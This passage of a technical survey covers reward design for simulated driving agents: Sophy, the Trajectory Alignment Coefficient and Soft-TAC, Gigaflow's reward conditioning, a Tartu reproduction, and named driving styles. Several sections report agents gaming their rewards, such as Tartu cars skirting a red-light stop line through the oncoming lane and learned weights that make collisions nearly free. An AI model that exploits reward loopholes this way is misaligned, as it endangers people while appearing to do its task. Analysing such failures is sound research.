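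The Sophy cars used two policies in the October race on Sarthe. One that behaved acceptably in the crowded start drove the first 2,100 metres, then a slightly more competitive one took over. The leading Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and slid to last place, though it recovered and won. Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

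### Checking a reward against a person's choices

Training a version of Sophy to drive in traffic took 7 to 12 days, so the designers had to wait that long to see the effect of new weights. It is much quicker to take two recorded drives, ask a person which is better, and check whether the reward function gives that one the higher return. Knox and colleagues made this kind of check on a single pair when they compared a crash with a parked car. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), which scores a reward function on a whole set of pairs. A trajectory is the record of a drive.

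Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, define it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q), so a reward function that matches the person's ranking on eight pairs out of ten scores 0.6. Complete agreement scores 1, random guessing about 0, and complete disagreement −1. The score depends only on the order of the drives, not on how far apart their rewards are.

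To see whether this score helps people choose weights, the researchers recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate. The task was Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight weights. One of the researchers had already chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Every participant saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights until satisfied. All participants could see each clip's return under their current weights, but only six also saw the TAC.

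The researchers then trained landers with everyone's final weights. With the TAC, the landers touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% without it. Participants who had the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. But the individual results varied enormously:

| Group | Success rate for each participant's weights |
|---|---|
| With TAC | 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17%, 0% |
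| Without TAC | 99%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but one more success in the second group would have doubled its average. Tuning was also still slow, taking an average of 44 weight changes with the score and 50 without it.

A high TAC didn't guarantee a good lander, either. The simulation's default weights score only 0.62, yet landers trained on them reached the pad every time. One participant set seven weights to zero and gave 1,000 points for a safe landing. These weights scored 0.73, but landers trained on them succeeded only 17% of the time. Such a reward ranks finished attempts sensibly, but it gives an untrained lander no guidance until it happens to land safely. TAC measures only the ranking, not how easily a lander can learn from the reward.

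TAC can still save time as a filter. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate rewards for Gran Turismo 7 and trained cars only on the ones that scored highest. A second model watched videos of the trained cars and supplied the preferences. They report cars competitive with Sophy, although a person still gave feedback on the best car in each round. They mention that most people understand an instruction like good sportsmanship but can't readily put it into numbers. Sophy's designers had the same difficulty with fault.

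### Learning weights from pairs of drives

Manual tuning remained slow even with the TAC, so Muslimani and colleagues learned the weights automatically. Their method uses pairs of drives in which a person has marked the one they preferred, whereas Abbeel and Ng had estimated weights from demonstrations.

The TAC itself is awkward to maximise because it only counts pairs. A small change in the weights usually changes no rankings, so the score stays the same and the learner doesn't know which way to go. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with a smooth curve:

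Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two drives, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the person preferred the second. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and α sets how steep the function is. A pair that the reward ranks by a wide margin therefore contributes nearly 1 if the ranking is correct and nearly −1 if it is wrong. Small changes in the weights now change the score slightly, so the learner can raise the score by adjusting the weights in small steps.

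The usual alternative, *cross-entropy*, converts the difference in returns into a probability that the person prefers the first drive, and penalises the learner when the actual label was improbable. This penalty keeps growing as the learner gets a pair more badly wrong, whereas Soft-TAC's levels off. Muslimani and colleagues show the effect with one weight and five labels, one of them deliberately wrong. Under cross-entropy, each of the four correct labels pushes the weight up with a force of 0.3 to 0.4, but the wrong one pushes it down with a force of about 1.5, so the weight hardly moves. Under Soft-TAC, the wrong label soon has almost no influence, and the weight rises to about 2.3.

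They also prove that Soft-TAC finds the same best reward with noisy labels as with clean ones, as long as fewer than half the labels for each pair are wrong. The proof assumes that some reward function of the chosen form fits every clean label and that α is infinitely large, whereas the experiments used an α of 1.

Ignoring labels that are hard to fit helps when they are mistakes, but some may be correct for a reason that the features don't capture. For example, a rater might excuse a car's collision because the other driver caused it. A reward whose collision feature doesn't account for fault can't fit that label, so Soft-TAC may treat it as noise.

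The first test in Gran Turismo 7 was to make a car faster when driving alone. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of drives automatically by lap time and learned only the weight on progress.

| Method | Progress weight | TAC | Lap time on Sarthe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | not reported | 276.0 s |
| Cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 s |
| Soft-TAC | 3.9 to 8.2 | 0.97 | 270.7 s |

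Since all the other weights stayed fixed, a progress weight of 7 makes every penalty one-seventh as important relative to progress, so driving closer to the car's limits can be worth the penalties. The two learned rewards rank the recorded drives almost equally well, but the cars trained on them differ by seven seconds per lap. Rewards with a nearly perfect TAC can therefore still produce quite different driving.

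### An aggressive car and a timid one

For the two racing styles, Muslimani and colleagues collected 79 drives from a car whose style they could vary. Domain experts watched three to five videos at a time and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, which produced 118 pairs. The researchers don't say how many experts took part.

They learned two weights for each style. The overtaking weight multiplies the metres gained on nearby opponents, as in Sophy's passing term. The collision weight multiplies a penalty equal to the squared difference in velocity between the two cars. The default reward sets both at 0.5 and progress at 1. Six learning runs for each style each produced a pair of weights and a newly trained car. (An appendix gives nine runs for the aggressive style without explaining the difference.)

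In the test, the car started last and chased 19 built-in drivers for three laps of Sarthe (about 41 km). The researchers repeated the test with all 552 cars in the game. The figures are averages per race, and places gained are counted from the starting position.

| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Contacts | Times off track | Overtaking attempts | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
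| *Aggressive comparison* | | | | | | |
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.2 to 1.7 | 0 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Soft-TAC | 2.7 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.1 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| *Timid comparison* | | | | | | |
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.2 to 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

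The Soft-TAC cars clearly differ in style. The aggressive one made 24 times as many contacts as the timid one, tried to overtake three times as often and finished about a place and a half higher. (The paper gives the timid collision weight as 2.4, which fits five of the six runs. The other reached 4.87.)

The aggressive car did no better than the default. Its overtaking weight was more than five times as large, but it attempted to overtake just as often. It hit other cars two and a half times as often, with about ten contacts for each place gained compared with the default's three. It also finished slightly lower, although that difference could be chance. Muslimani and colleagues note that heavy contact can cause a spin and that running off the track slows the car.

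The two default rows come from the same weights, yet one car made about twice as many contacts as the other, probably because of how the researchers chose which saved version of each car to test. For the aggressive comparison, they discarded the slowest versions and those with few overtaking attempts, then took the most aggressive of the rest. For the timid comparison, they kept only the versions with the fewest attempts. They treated every reward the same way, so the comparisons within each half of the table are fair, but some of the gap between the aggressive and timid cars comes from this selection. With the default weights, selection alone raised the contacts from 4.4 to 9.3, much less than the rise from 1 to 24 with the learned weights.

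The experts' labels agree with the weights only for the aggressive style. The aggressive reward has a TAC of 0.77, so it ranks about 104 of the 118 pairs as the experts did. The timid reward has a TAC of about −0.27, so it matches the experts on only about 43 pairs, fewer than the 59 expected by chance. In the other 75, it gives the higher return to the more aggressive drive.

Muslimani and colleagues list this figure without discussing it. Their limits on the weights may explain it. Each weight had to stay between 0 and 15, and the timid overtaking weight was exactly 0 in every run with both methods. The fixed terms, such as progress, presumably favour faster and more aggressive drives. Only a negative overtaking weight, which would penalise gaining on other cars, could have offset that directly.

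The trained car was still timid, even though the reward ranks the 79 recorded drives badly. Training searches for the best way to drive under the new weights rather than choosing among those recordings. The new weights remove the reward for overtaking and make the collision penalty about five times as large, which favours more cautious driving. A designer who relied on the TAC would therefore have rejected a reward that produced a timid car. The reward still contradicts most of the labels, which a designer would not have noticed by looking only at the finished car.

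### A collision weight near zero on the road

The experts' labels recorded which drive was more aggressive, and the researchers describe aggressive driving partly by its collisions, so it isn't surprising that learning from those labels removed the collision penalty. Cross-entropy reached the weight's lower limit of 0 in all six aggressive runs. Without that limit, the weight might have fallen below 0, which would have rewarded the car for contact, as happened with Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver.

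In a racing game, hitting another car still lowers the reward when the collision weight is zero, because a car that spins loses progress. On a road, most of the harm from a crash is to people, and a reward based on progress doesn't include that harm. A car that could push a cyclist aside without slowing down would lose almost no reward by doing so.

Converting the weights into time shows how each style trades contact against progress. If the game measures velocity in metres per second, a contact at a velocity difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h) has a raw penalty of 100. At Sarthe's average racing speed, a car earns about 49 points a second for progress.

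| Reward | Cost of the contact | Progress time worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, average weight 0.06 | 6 points | 0.1 s |
| Default, 0.5 | 50 points | 1 s |
| Timid, 2.4 | 240 points | 5 s |

A complete pass, from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres ahead, earns the aggressive car another 167 points, enough to offset the penalties for about 28 such contacts. The fixed terms are based on Sophy's and may include its flat penalty for any collision, which would raise these penalties somewhat.

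Even under the timid reward, a 36 km/h impact is therefore worthwhile if it saves a little over five seconds. The timid car made about one contact every 41 km and the aggressive car about one every 1.7 km, compared with one police-reported crash every 2,000 km for Knox and colleagues' drunk teenage driver. A racing contact is often much less serious than a reported crash, but the timid car is timid only by the standards of this game.

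A designer who wanted an assertive car for the road could learn every weight except the collision weight from people's preferences, but would have to raise the collision weight as the overtaking weight rose. If the collision weight stayed fixed at a safe level, raising the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.8 would make the collision penalty less than a fifth as large as before, relative to the reward for passing.

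## One driving network trained on many sets of weights

Each style in the Gran Turismo experiments needed its own reward weights and its own training run. *Reward conditioning* trains one network on many sets of weights in a single run, giving the network the current set as an input. A user can then choose a style by entering weights, without retraining.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driver this way in Gigaflow, a simulator they built for the purpose. (The name now commonly refers to the driver too.) The procedure is as follows:

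1. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws a separate set of weights at random for every driver on the road.
2. Each driver's network receives its own weights as extra inputs, next to the lanes, traffic lights and nearby cars.
3. Training scores each driver by its own weights, so the same collision may lower one driver's reward far more than another's.
4. All drivers share one network, and all their experience goes into adjusting it.
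5. After training, the user fixes the weights, and the network drives in the style it learned for them.

Ordinary training searches for a policy π that maximises w · μ(π) for a single list of weights w. Reward conditioning maximises the average of w · μ(π_w) over the lists the simulator might draw, where π_w is the network's behaviour when given w.

### The weights and their ranges

The simulator draws each value uniformly from its range:

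| Term | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint or final goal reached within a given radius | radius 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | −weight for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −weight for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded, per step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | up to −weight per second for facing against the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
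| Wrong-way speed | increases the lane-direction penalty with speed | 0 to 1 |
| Lane centring | about −weight per second for each metre from the preferred position | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Lane bias | moves the preferred position off the lane centre | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Reversing | −weight per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Forward speed | +0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s | fixed |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when stationary | fixed |

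Some of these ranges are very wide. At 15 m/s, a driver with the highest lane-direction and wrong-way values loses about 0.4 points for every second on the wrong side of the road, so two and a half seconds cancel the reward for reaching a goal. A driver with the lowest values could stay there for over an hour before losing as much. Most sampled values are far above the minimum, which is why only a few drivers go against the traffic.

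The collision penalty can make waiting better than taking even a small crash risk, although it looks mild by comparison. At the highest weight, a crash at 15 m/s subtracts 4.5 points. Assuming that a crash ends the drive, a driver with one goal left does better by going ahead than by staying parked if the crash probability is below 18%. But a two-second wait lowers the value of the goal by only 0.7%, because the discount factor is 0.999 and a training step lasts 0.3 seconds. Going ahead is therefore better than waiting only if the crash probability is below about 0.1%. The equivalent threshold for CaRL's reward was 15%, mostly because CaRL discounts the future much faster.

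Discounting also affects the red-light weight. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training, because a driver maximising discounted reward would otherwise gain from running the long ones. A ten-second wait reduces the discounted reward for each remaining goal by about 3%, and a driver has between one and four goals. Waiting therefore gives more reward than running the light for any red-light weight above about 0.13, and often for much smaller weights. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 1 should not change the driver's behaviour at such a light.

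### Why the other drivers should vary

Each driver can observe its neighbours' positions, speeds and sizes, but not their goals or weights. At a junction, it can't tell whether the car coming from the side has a collision weight of 3 or 0. Driving that is safe only if everyone else brakes will sometimes end in a crash, so training should favour driving that allows for the different things other drivers might do. Drivers would have less reason to learn this if they all had the same weights.

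Random weights don't produce every kind of bad driver, because each simulated driver still pursues its own reward competently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore added driving errors separately. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The network doesn't train on these drivers' experience, so it learns to cope with them without picking up their errors.

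### What the training produced

A full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than $5 per million km, or at most about $8,000 in total. The network is small, with six million parameters, half of them in a part that estimates future reward during training.

Without further training, the same network beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks:

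| Benchmark | Best earlier result | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, with reacting traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax, with simulated traffic | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

(Waymax replays recorded scenes from Waymo's cars. It has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the one used here. The CARLA comparisons are with rule-based drivers, which the team reran in its own set-up.)

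Gigaflow's driver collided in 187 of the 44,097 Waymax scenes. The team watched all 187 and judged that the driver was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five. In the others, either the scene began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian, or the car couldn't avoid the simulated traffic, such as a vehicle swerving into it.

The best-known result comes from a separate test in which Gigaflow averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million km between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and with one study of ride-hailing in San Francisco that found a crash every 24,800 km. But the simulated drivers had much easier conditions. All 50 on each map were copies of the same network with the same cautious weights. The test also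 removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, let the drivers decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and made every vehicle look slightly larger to them than it was. The result shows that careful copies can share a road with very few incidents, but it is weak evidence of how one of them would fare among people.

The network's driving only partly resembles human driving. It scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of realism, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving and 0.50 for leaving every vehicle parked. It was weakest on speed, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.56 for the recordings.

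### Which weights changed the route

To find out which inputs affect the driving most, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random settings and ran the network with each one in recorded nuPlan scenes. They grouped the resulting paths by shape and calculated which input best predicted a path's group. Then they fixed that input and repeated the analysis to find the next one, for up to six inputs.

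The lane bias came first, and it affected the car's choice of lane as well as its position within the lane. A car that prefers to sit to the right of centre picks the left-hand lane, where it has more room before the road edge. The goal radius came second, because a small radius forces the car to change lanes to get close enough to its goal. The lane-centring weight came third. A high weight keeps the car in its lane even when changing lanes would get it to its goal sooner.

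The next two were comfort and lane direction. A low comfort weight leads to sharper turns, which help the car stay within its lane and collect more of the lane-centring reward. With a low lane-direction weight, the car makes a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. The wrong-way speed value came sixth, and low values lead to wider turns. The paper attributes this to a reward for staying centred at higher speeds, but the printed formula has no such reward and only penalises driving against the lane.

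The collision, off-road and red-light weights are missing from the top six, but they may still affect driving. A short recorded scene rarely forces a choice between crashing and arriving, so drivers with very different collision weights can take the same path through it. A designer who tested styles only on ordinary traffic could easily conclude that the safety weights don't matter. The paper reports that a lower red-light weight makes the car more likely to run red lights, but gives no rate.

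### A partial reproduction in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) reports measurements for some of the weights missing from that list. The Estonian team used Gigaflow's approach as a step towards driving a real car in Tartu. They used PufferDrive, an open simulator, with a detailed map of the city containing 436 km of lanes, whereas Gigaflow had used variants of eight synthetic maps. They trained two networks, one similar to Gigaflow's and one Transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

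| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Gigaflow-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 638,000 | 596,000 |
| Driving practice | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymax score | 99.2 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| Waymax collisions | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

In CARLA, the Transformer scored far lower than Gigaflow, losing most of its points by running red lights, ignoring stop signs and taking wrong turnings. It hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's own maps, and the amount of practice, the network size and the reward also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed. In preliminary experiments, larger networks made little difference.

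The Tartu reward has no penalty for ignoring a stop line, because the city's map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs and the researchers didn't want a car that stops at every yield sign. They also found Gigaflow's description contradictory on whether it penalised running stop signs. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, in 24% the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on dangerously.

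They also watched 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. About 84% apparently came from a difference in definitions, since CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car exploited the fact that the simulated stop line spans only the lane entering the junction, and drove round it through the oncoming lane.

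The test weights help to explain this, because crossing the line subtracts 1 point, while two seconds in the oncoming lane subtract at most 0.5. A higher red-light weight would only make the detour more attractive compared with crossing the line. Sisask and colleagues propose penalising the car for driving through the junction on red, whichever way it gets in. They are puzzled that Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights, although its lights were apparently very similar.

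### Traffic rules nobody rewarded

Drivers might learn to follow some rules without a reward for doing so, because the rules help them avoid each other. Sisask and colleagues tested this by staging scenes on the Tartu map and judging the Transformer's driving by hand.

| Rule | Scenes | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | 128 | Changed to the correct lane in 127, but only 1–3 seconds before left turns |
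| Give way when joining a main road | 63 | No collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Let a waiting pedestrian cross | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Give way to a pedestrian already crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, cut in front in 15% |

In a second test, the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, and the order of passing changed in only one of the 63 scenes. The cars had evidently learned to settle who goes first from positions and speeds, making almost no use of the road marking. The main-road result is therefore unlikely to come from a partly learned priority rule, although it looks that way. A person on the main road, by contrast, expects the other car to wait and would not slow down for it.

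Similarly, passing just behind a pedestrian avoids a collision and saves time, which is all the reward encourages, but few pedestrians would consider it giving way.

### Measuring the effect of a weight

The researchers also checked whether drivers with different weights behaved differently. During the last tenth of the Transformer's training, they recorded events and the weights of the drivers involved. Because the simulator assigns weights at random, this is in effect a large randomised experiment, so differences between drivers with high and low weights can be attributed to the weights.

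The off-road weight ranged from 0 to 1. Drivers with weights near 0 hit the road edge much more often than those with higher weights, but the rate was flat above about 0.25. Sisask and colleagues suggest that hitting the edge brings so little benefit that even a small penalty prevents it.

Collisions depend on both drivers. Pairs in which both had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one driver had such a low weight in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected if the weight had no effect. A pair with one such driver therefore collided nearly four times as often as a pair with none, and a pair with two about 13 times as often. If one driver's weight was low, the other's made little difference. A careful driver can't always avoid a careless one, which is another reason not to expect Gigaflow's 3 million km in traffic that includes both.

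The lane bias made cars drive at about the offset they had been given, except near the maximum of 0.3 metres to the right, probably because the road edge was in the way.

The paper reports effects for only these three of the eight randomised inputs. The table combines them with the results from Gigaflow.

| Input | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Lane bias | Strong in both; also changes the choice of lane |
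| Goal radius | Strong; a small radius forces lane changes |
| Lane centring | Strong; high values discourage lane changes |
| Comfort | Moderate; low values give sharper turns and better lane-keeping |
| Lane direction | Moderate; low values allow U-turns |
| Wrong-way speed | Smaller; low values give wider turns, for unclear reasons |
| Collision | Not in Gigaflow's top six; in Tartu, far more collisions below 0.1 |
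| Off-road | Not in Gigaflow's top six; in Tartu, an effect only below about 0.25 |
| Red light | Not in Gigaflow's top six; no rate from either team |
| Reversing | Not in Gigaflow's top six; some cars make three-point turns while others drive round the block |

### One careful driver

Variety is useful in training, but a car on the road needs one dependable style. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a driver that works from camera images. They first trained a teacher much as in Gigaflow, with random weights and exact positions as input. A second network learned to plan the same paths from simple computer-drawn pictures, receiving the same weights as the teacher, and the team then adapted its vision to real photographs. For the tests, they fixed the weights at a setting they call the "careful-driver" setting:

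| Input | Training range | Careful driver | Gigaflow's safe setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Off-road | 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Red light | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lane direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Lane centring | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 | 0.00375 |
| Forward speed | 0 to 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Time | 0 to 0.00005 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
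| Reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Speeding | 0 to 1 | 0 | no such term |
| Goal radius | 2 to 12 m | 5 m | 10 m |
| Speed allowed above the recorded driver's maximum | 1 to 5 m/s | 5 m/s | no such term |

The paper doesn't explain how the team chose these values and reports no comparison with other settings. Nine of the values match those in Gigaflow's long-distance test, apart from rounding, so the team probably took them from there. The comfort weight of 0.05 was in the middle of Gigaflow's range but is at the top of this paper's range.

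The speeding weight is zero, which is odd for a careful driver. The speed limit in this setting is 18 km/h above the human driver's highest speed in the recording. The simulator also caps vehicles' speed, which may make the penalty unnecessary, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes, the careful driver scored 38.5, and the same kind of network trained to imitate people scored 35.7. In the hardest scenes, where other cars behave aggressively, the careful driver scored only 21.6, against 32.5 for the imitation-trained network. Rowe and colleagues watched the drives and found that the careful driver gave way to these cars and often got stuck, while the other network drove fast enough to get away from them. The imitation-trained network also hit things harder, at an average of 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the careful driver.

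The network could have run with bolder weights without retraining. The paper reports results only for the careful weights, so it isn't clear whether those weights or the training itself caused the car to get stuck.

### Choosing ranges instead of weights

Reward conditioning lets a designer postpone the choice of weights, but someone still has to choose their ranges before training. If Gigaflow's driver takes too many risks at a collision weight of 3, a user can enter 6, but the network was never trained with that value. It might drive more carefully, no differently, or erratically. None of the three papers reports a test outside the training ranges.

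Settings inside the ranges can be rare too. Gigaflow's safe setting puts five inputs at their maximum. If the inputs are drawn independently, all five fall in the top tenth of their ranges once in 100,000 draws, which still leaves about five weeks of practice out of 9,500 years. Sisask and colleagues put six weights at their maximum for their tests. By the same calculation, their Transformer had about nine minutes of practice with all six in the top tenth. A network can generalise from similar settings, so it doesn't need much practice with each one, but so little practice may have contributed to the poor results. Testing a more central setting would be an easy check.

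Uniform draws also give the network most of its practice at weights where changes have the least effect. Half of the drivers in the Tartu study had an off-road weight above 0.5, although raising it beyond 0.25 did not change the driving. For lane centring and lane direction, Sisask and colleagues took half the draws from the bottom tenth of the range. This gives the network more practice with small weights, but it also adds drivers who have little incentive to follow lanes, which changes the traffic that every other driver trains in. Changing how one weight is drawn can therefore alter how a driver behaves even when its own weights stay the same.

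The weights interact, so a user can't adjust comfort, caution and obedience separately. Lowering the comfort weight improves lane-keeping, and moving the preferred position within the lane changes which lane the car takes. In Tartu, a collision ends the drive only if the driver's collision weight is at least 0.5, so raising it from 0.49 to 0.5 barely changes the penalty but means that a car that crashes also loses all later rewards.

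Drawing each weight independently also produces combinations that are probably uncommon among people, such as the highest collision penalty with no penalty for running red lights. Drivers with these weights may be useful as practice opponents, but they take up training time that could go to styles somebody might want.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest choosing the final weights by adjusting them until the network drives as much as possible like a recorded driver whom the designer considers ideal. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but it needs much less computation than Abbeel and Ng's version, which had to train a new policy for every guess at the weights. However, it can only find styles that the network has learned, and they don't report trying it.

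## Cautious, normal and aggressive drivers as simulated traffic

Gigaflow's designers varied the weights to train one good driver. Other researchers use drivers trained this way as traffic to test a *planner*, the program that decides where an automated car goes next. A planner that can handle only polite traffic may fail on a real road, so testers want some cars that push in and others that hesitate. They choose fixed sets of reward weights and name each set. These names don't share a common scale, since the weights labelled "aggressive" are quite different in different papers. The cautious cars are often harder for a planner to deal with than the aggressive ones.

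### Two sets of weights called aggressive

In *RIFT*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) published weights for a normal and an aggressive driver. They began with Pluto, a network that had learned from recorded human driving to propose several paths and score them. They then used a weighted reward in CARLA to further train only the scoring, so their aggressive driver picks bolder paths from the same set of proposals.

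*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes a test of planners called BehaviorBench. Its cautious, normal and aggressive cars all come from one network, trained with reward conditioning as in Gigaflow. These are the two sets of weights:

| Term | Chen and colleagues: normal | aggressive | *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*: cautious | normal | aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
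| Off-road | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Comfort | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lane direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Wrong-way speed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lane centring | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0075 | 0.0038 | 0.00025 |
| Lane bias | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward speed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| Reversing | no such term | no such term | 0.0075 | 0.0038 | 0.00025 |
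| Top speed at which arriving counts | no such term | no such term | 5 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |

The changes between styles can be compared across the two formulas, although the collision weights of 20 and 3 can't. Chen and colleagues change two of their nine weights, dividing the collision weight by four and doubling the reward for speed. BehaviorBench divides five weights by about 15 and another by five, and removes the comfort penalty.

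The collision weights exaggerate the difference between styles, because both formulas also add a penalty that grows with speed. At 10 m/s, the total collision penalty in RIFT is 30 points for the normal driver and 15 for the aggressive one, while the reward for driving at that speed rises from 1 point per step to 2. With ten steps a second, one step of predicted collision cancels the reward for three seconds of driving for the normal driver and three-quarters of a second for the aggressive one. In BehaviorBench, the penalty at 10 m/s falls from 4 to 1.2, and the reward for reaching the goal stays at 1.

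Relative to progress, a collision counts about a quarter as much for RIFT's aggressive driver as for its normal one, and about 30% as much in BehaviorBench. The two papers set similar trade-offs here but differ in most other respects. RIFT's aggressive driver hurries, but it has the same penalties as the normal driver for leaving the road, harsh braking and poor lane-keeping. BehaviorBench's aggressive driver has little incentive to avoid any of these.

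Chen and colleagues give no weights for a cautious driver. BehaviorBench's has the same collision and off-road weights as its normal driver, since both weights are already at the top of the range used in training. Its caution has to come from the other terms, and some of them are odd choices. The lane bias makes it prefer a position half a metre off the lane centre. The car must also slow to 5 m/s (18 km/h) for its arrival to count, even if its goal is in the middle of moving traffic. (The paper calls this a target speed, but the formula checks it only on arrival.)

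The higher comfort weight may even make the cautious driver less safe. The penalty applies every tenth of a second while the car brakes harder than 3 m/s², so a full second of hard braking subtracts 1 point. A crash at 10 m/s subtracts 4 points and forfeits the 1 point for reaching the goal. Ignoring discounting, a second of hard braking to avoid a crash is worthwhile for the cautious driver only if the crash is at least 20% likely. The threshold is 10% for the normal driver, and the aggressive driver has no penalty for hard braking. Gigaflow used the same range of comfort weights but steps of 0.3 seconds, so its penalty for a second of hard braking was a third as large.

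### How the labelled drivers behave

RIFT's aggressive driver differs from the normal one mostly in the expected direction, but not by much. It covered 6% more distance and had 8.4 collisions per kilometre, compared with 6.8. The normal driver's figure has a standard deviation of 2.6 across three random seeds, so the difference in collisions could be chance. The time spent off the road rose more clearly, from 0.36% to 0.91%, although the off-road weight was the same. This fits the doubled reward for speed, which makes every penalty relatively smaller. Contrary to what one would expect, the tested car had slightly more time before a possible collision in aggressive traffic (2.9 seconds instead of 2.7), but that difference is also well within the noise.

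Chen and colleagues illustrate normal and aggressive driving with a car waiting at a stop sign on a single-lane road. The normal driver waits behind it, while the aggressive driver tries to overtake it and crashes.

Changing the training algorithm affected the driving far more than changing the style did. RIFT limits how strongly one very bad path can influence an update. When the researchers replaced this rule with a more common one and kept the normal weights, collisions fell from 6.8 to 2.0 per kilometre and the distance covered fell by a third. By these measures, the new driver is much more cautious than the normal one, although both have the same reward function.

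The normal driver isn't smooth either. Its acceleration or jerk exceeded the comfort limits 77% of the time, compared with 56% for Pluto before the extra training. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to abrupt switching between throttle and braking by the controller that carries out the planned path. The reward scores the planned path rather than the car's actual motion, so it underestimates the discomfort.

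For BehaviorBench, the researchers put a car of each style among vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the standard car-following formula. The aggressive car collided most, drove least comfortably and reached its goal most often. The cautious car reached its goal least often, as expected, but it collided slightly more often than the normal car. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* attributes this to the cautious car hesitating in dense traffic, which can cause collisions. The comfort penalty on hard braking could also contribute, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

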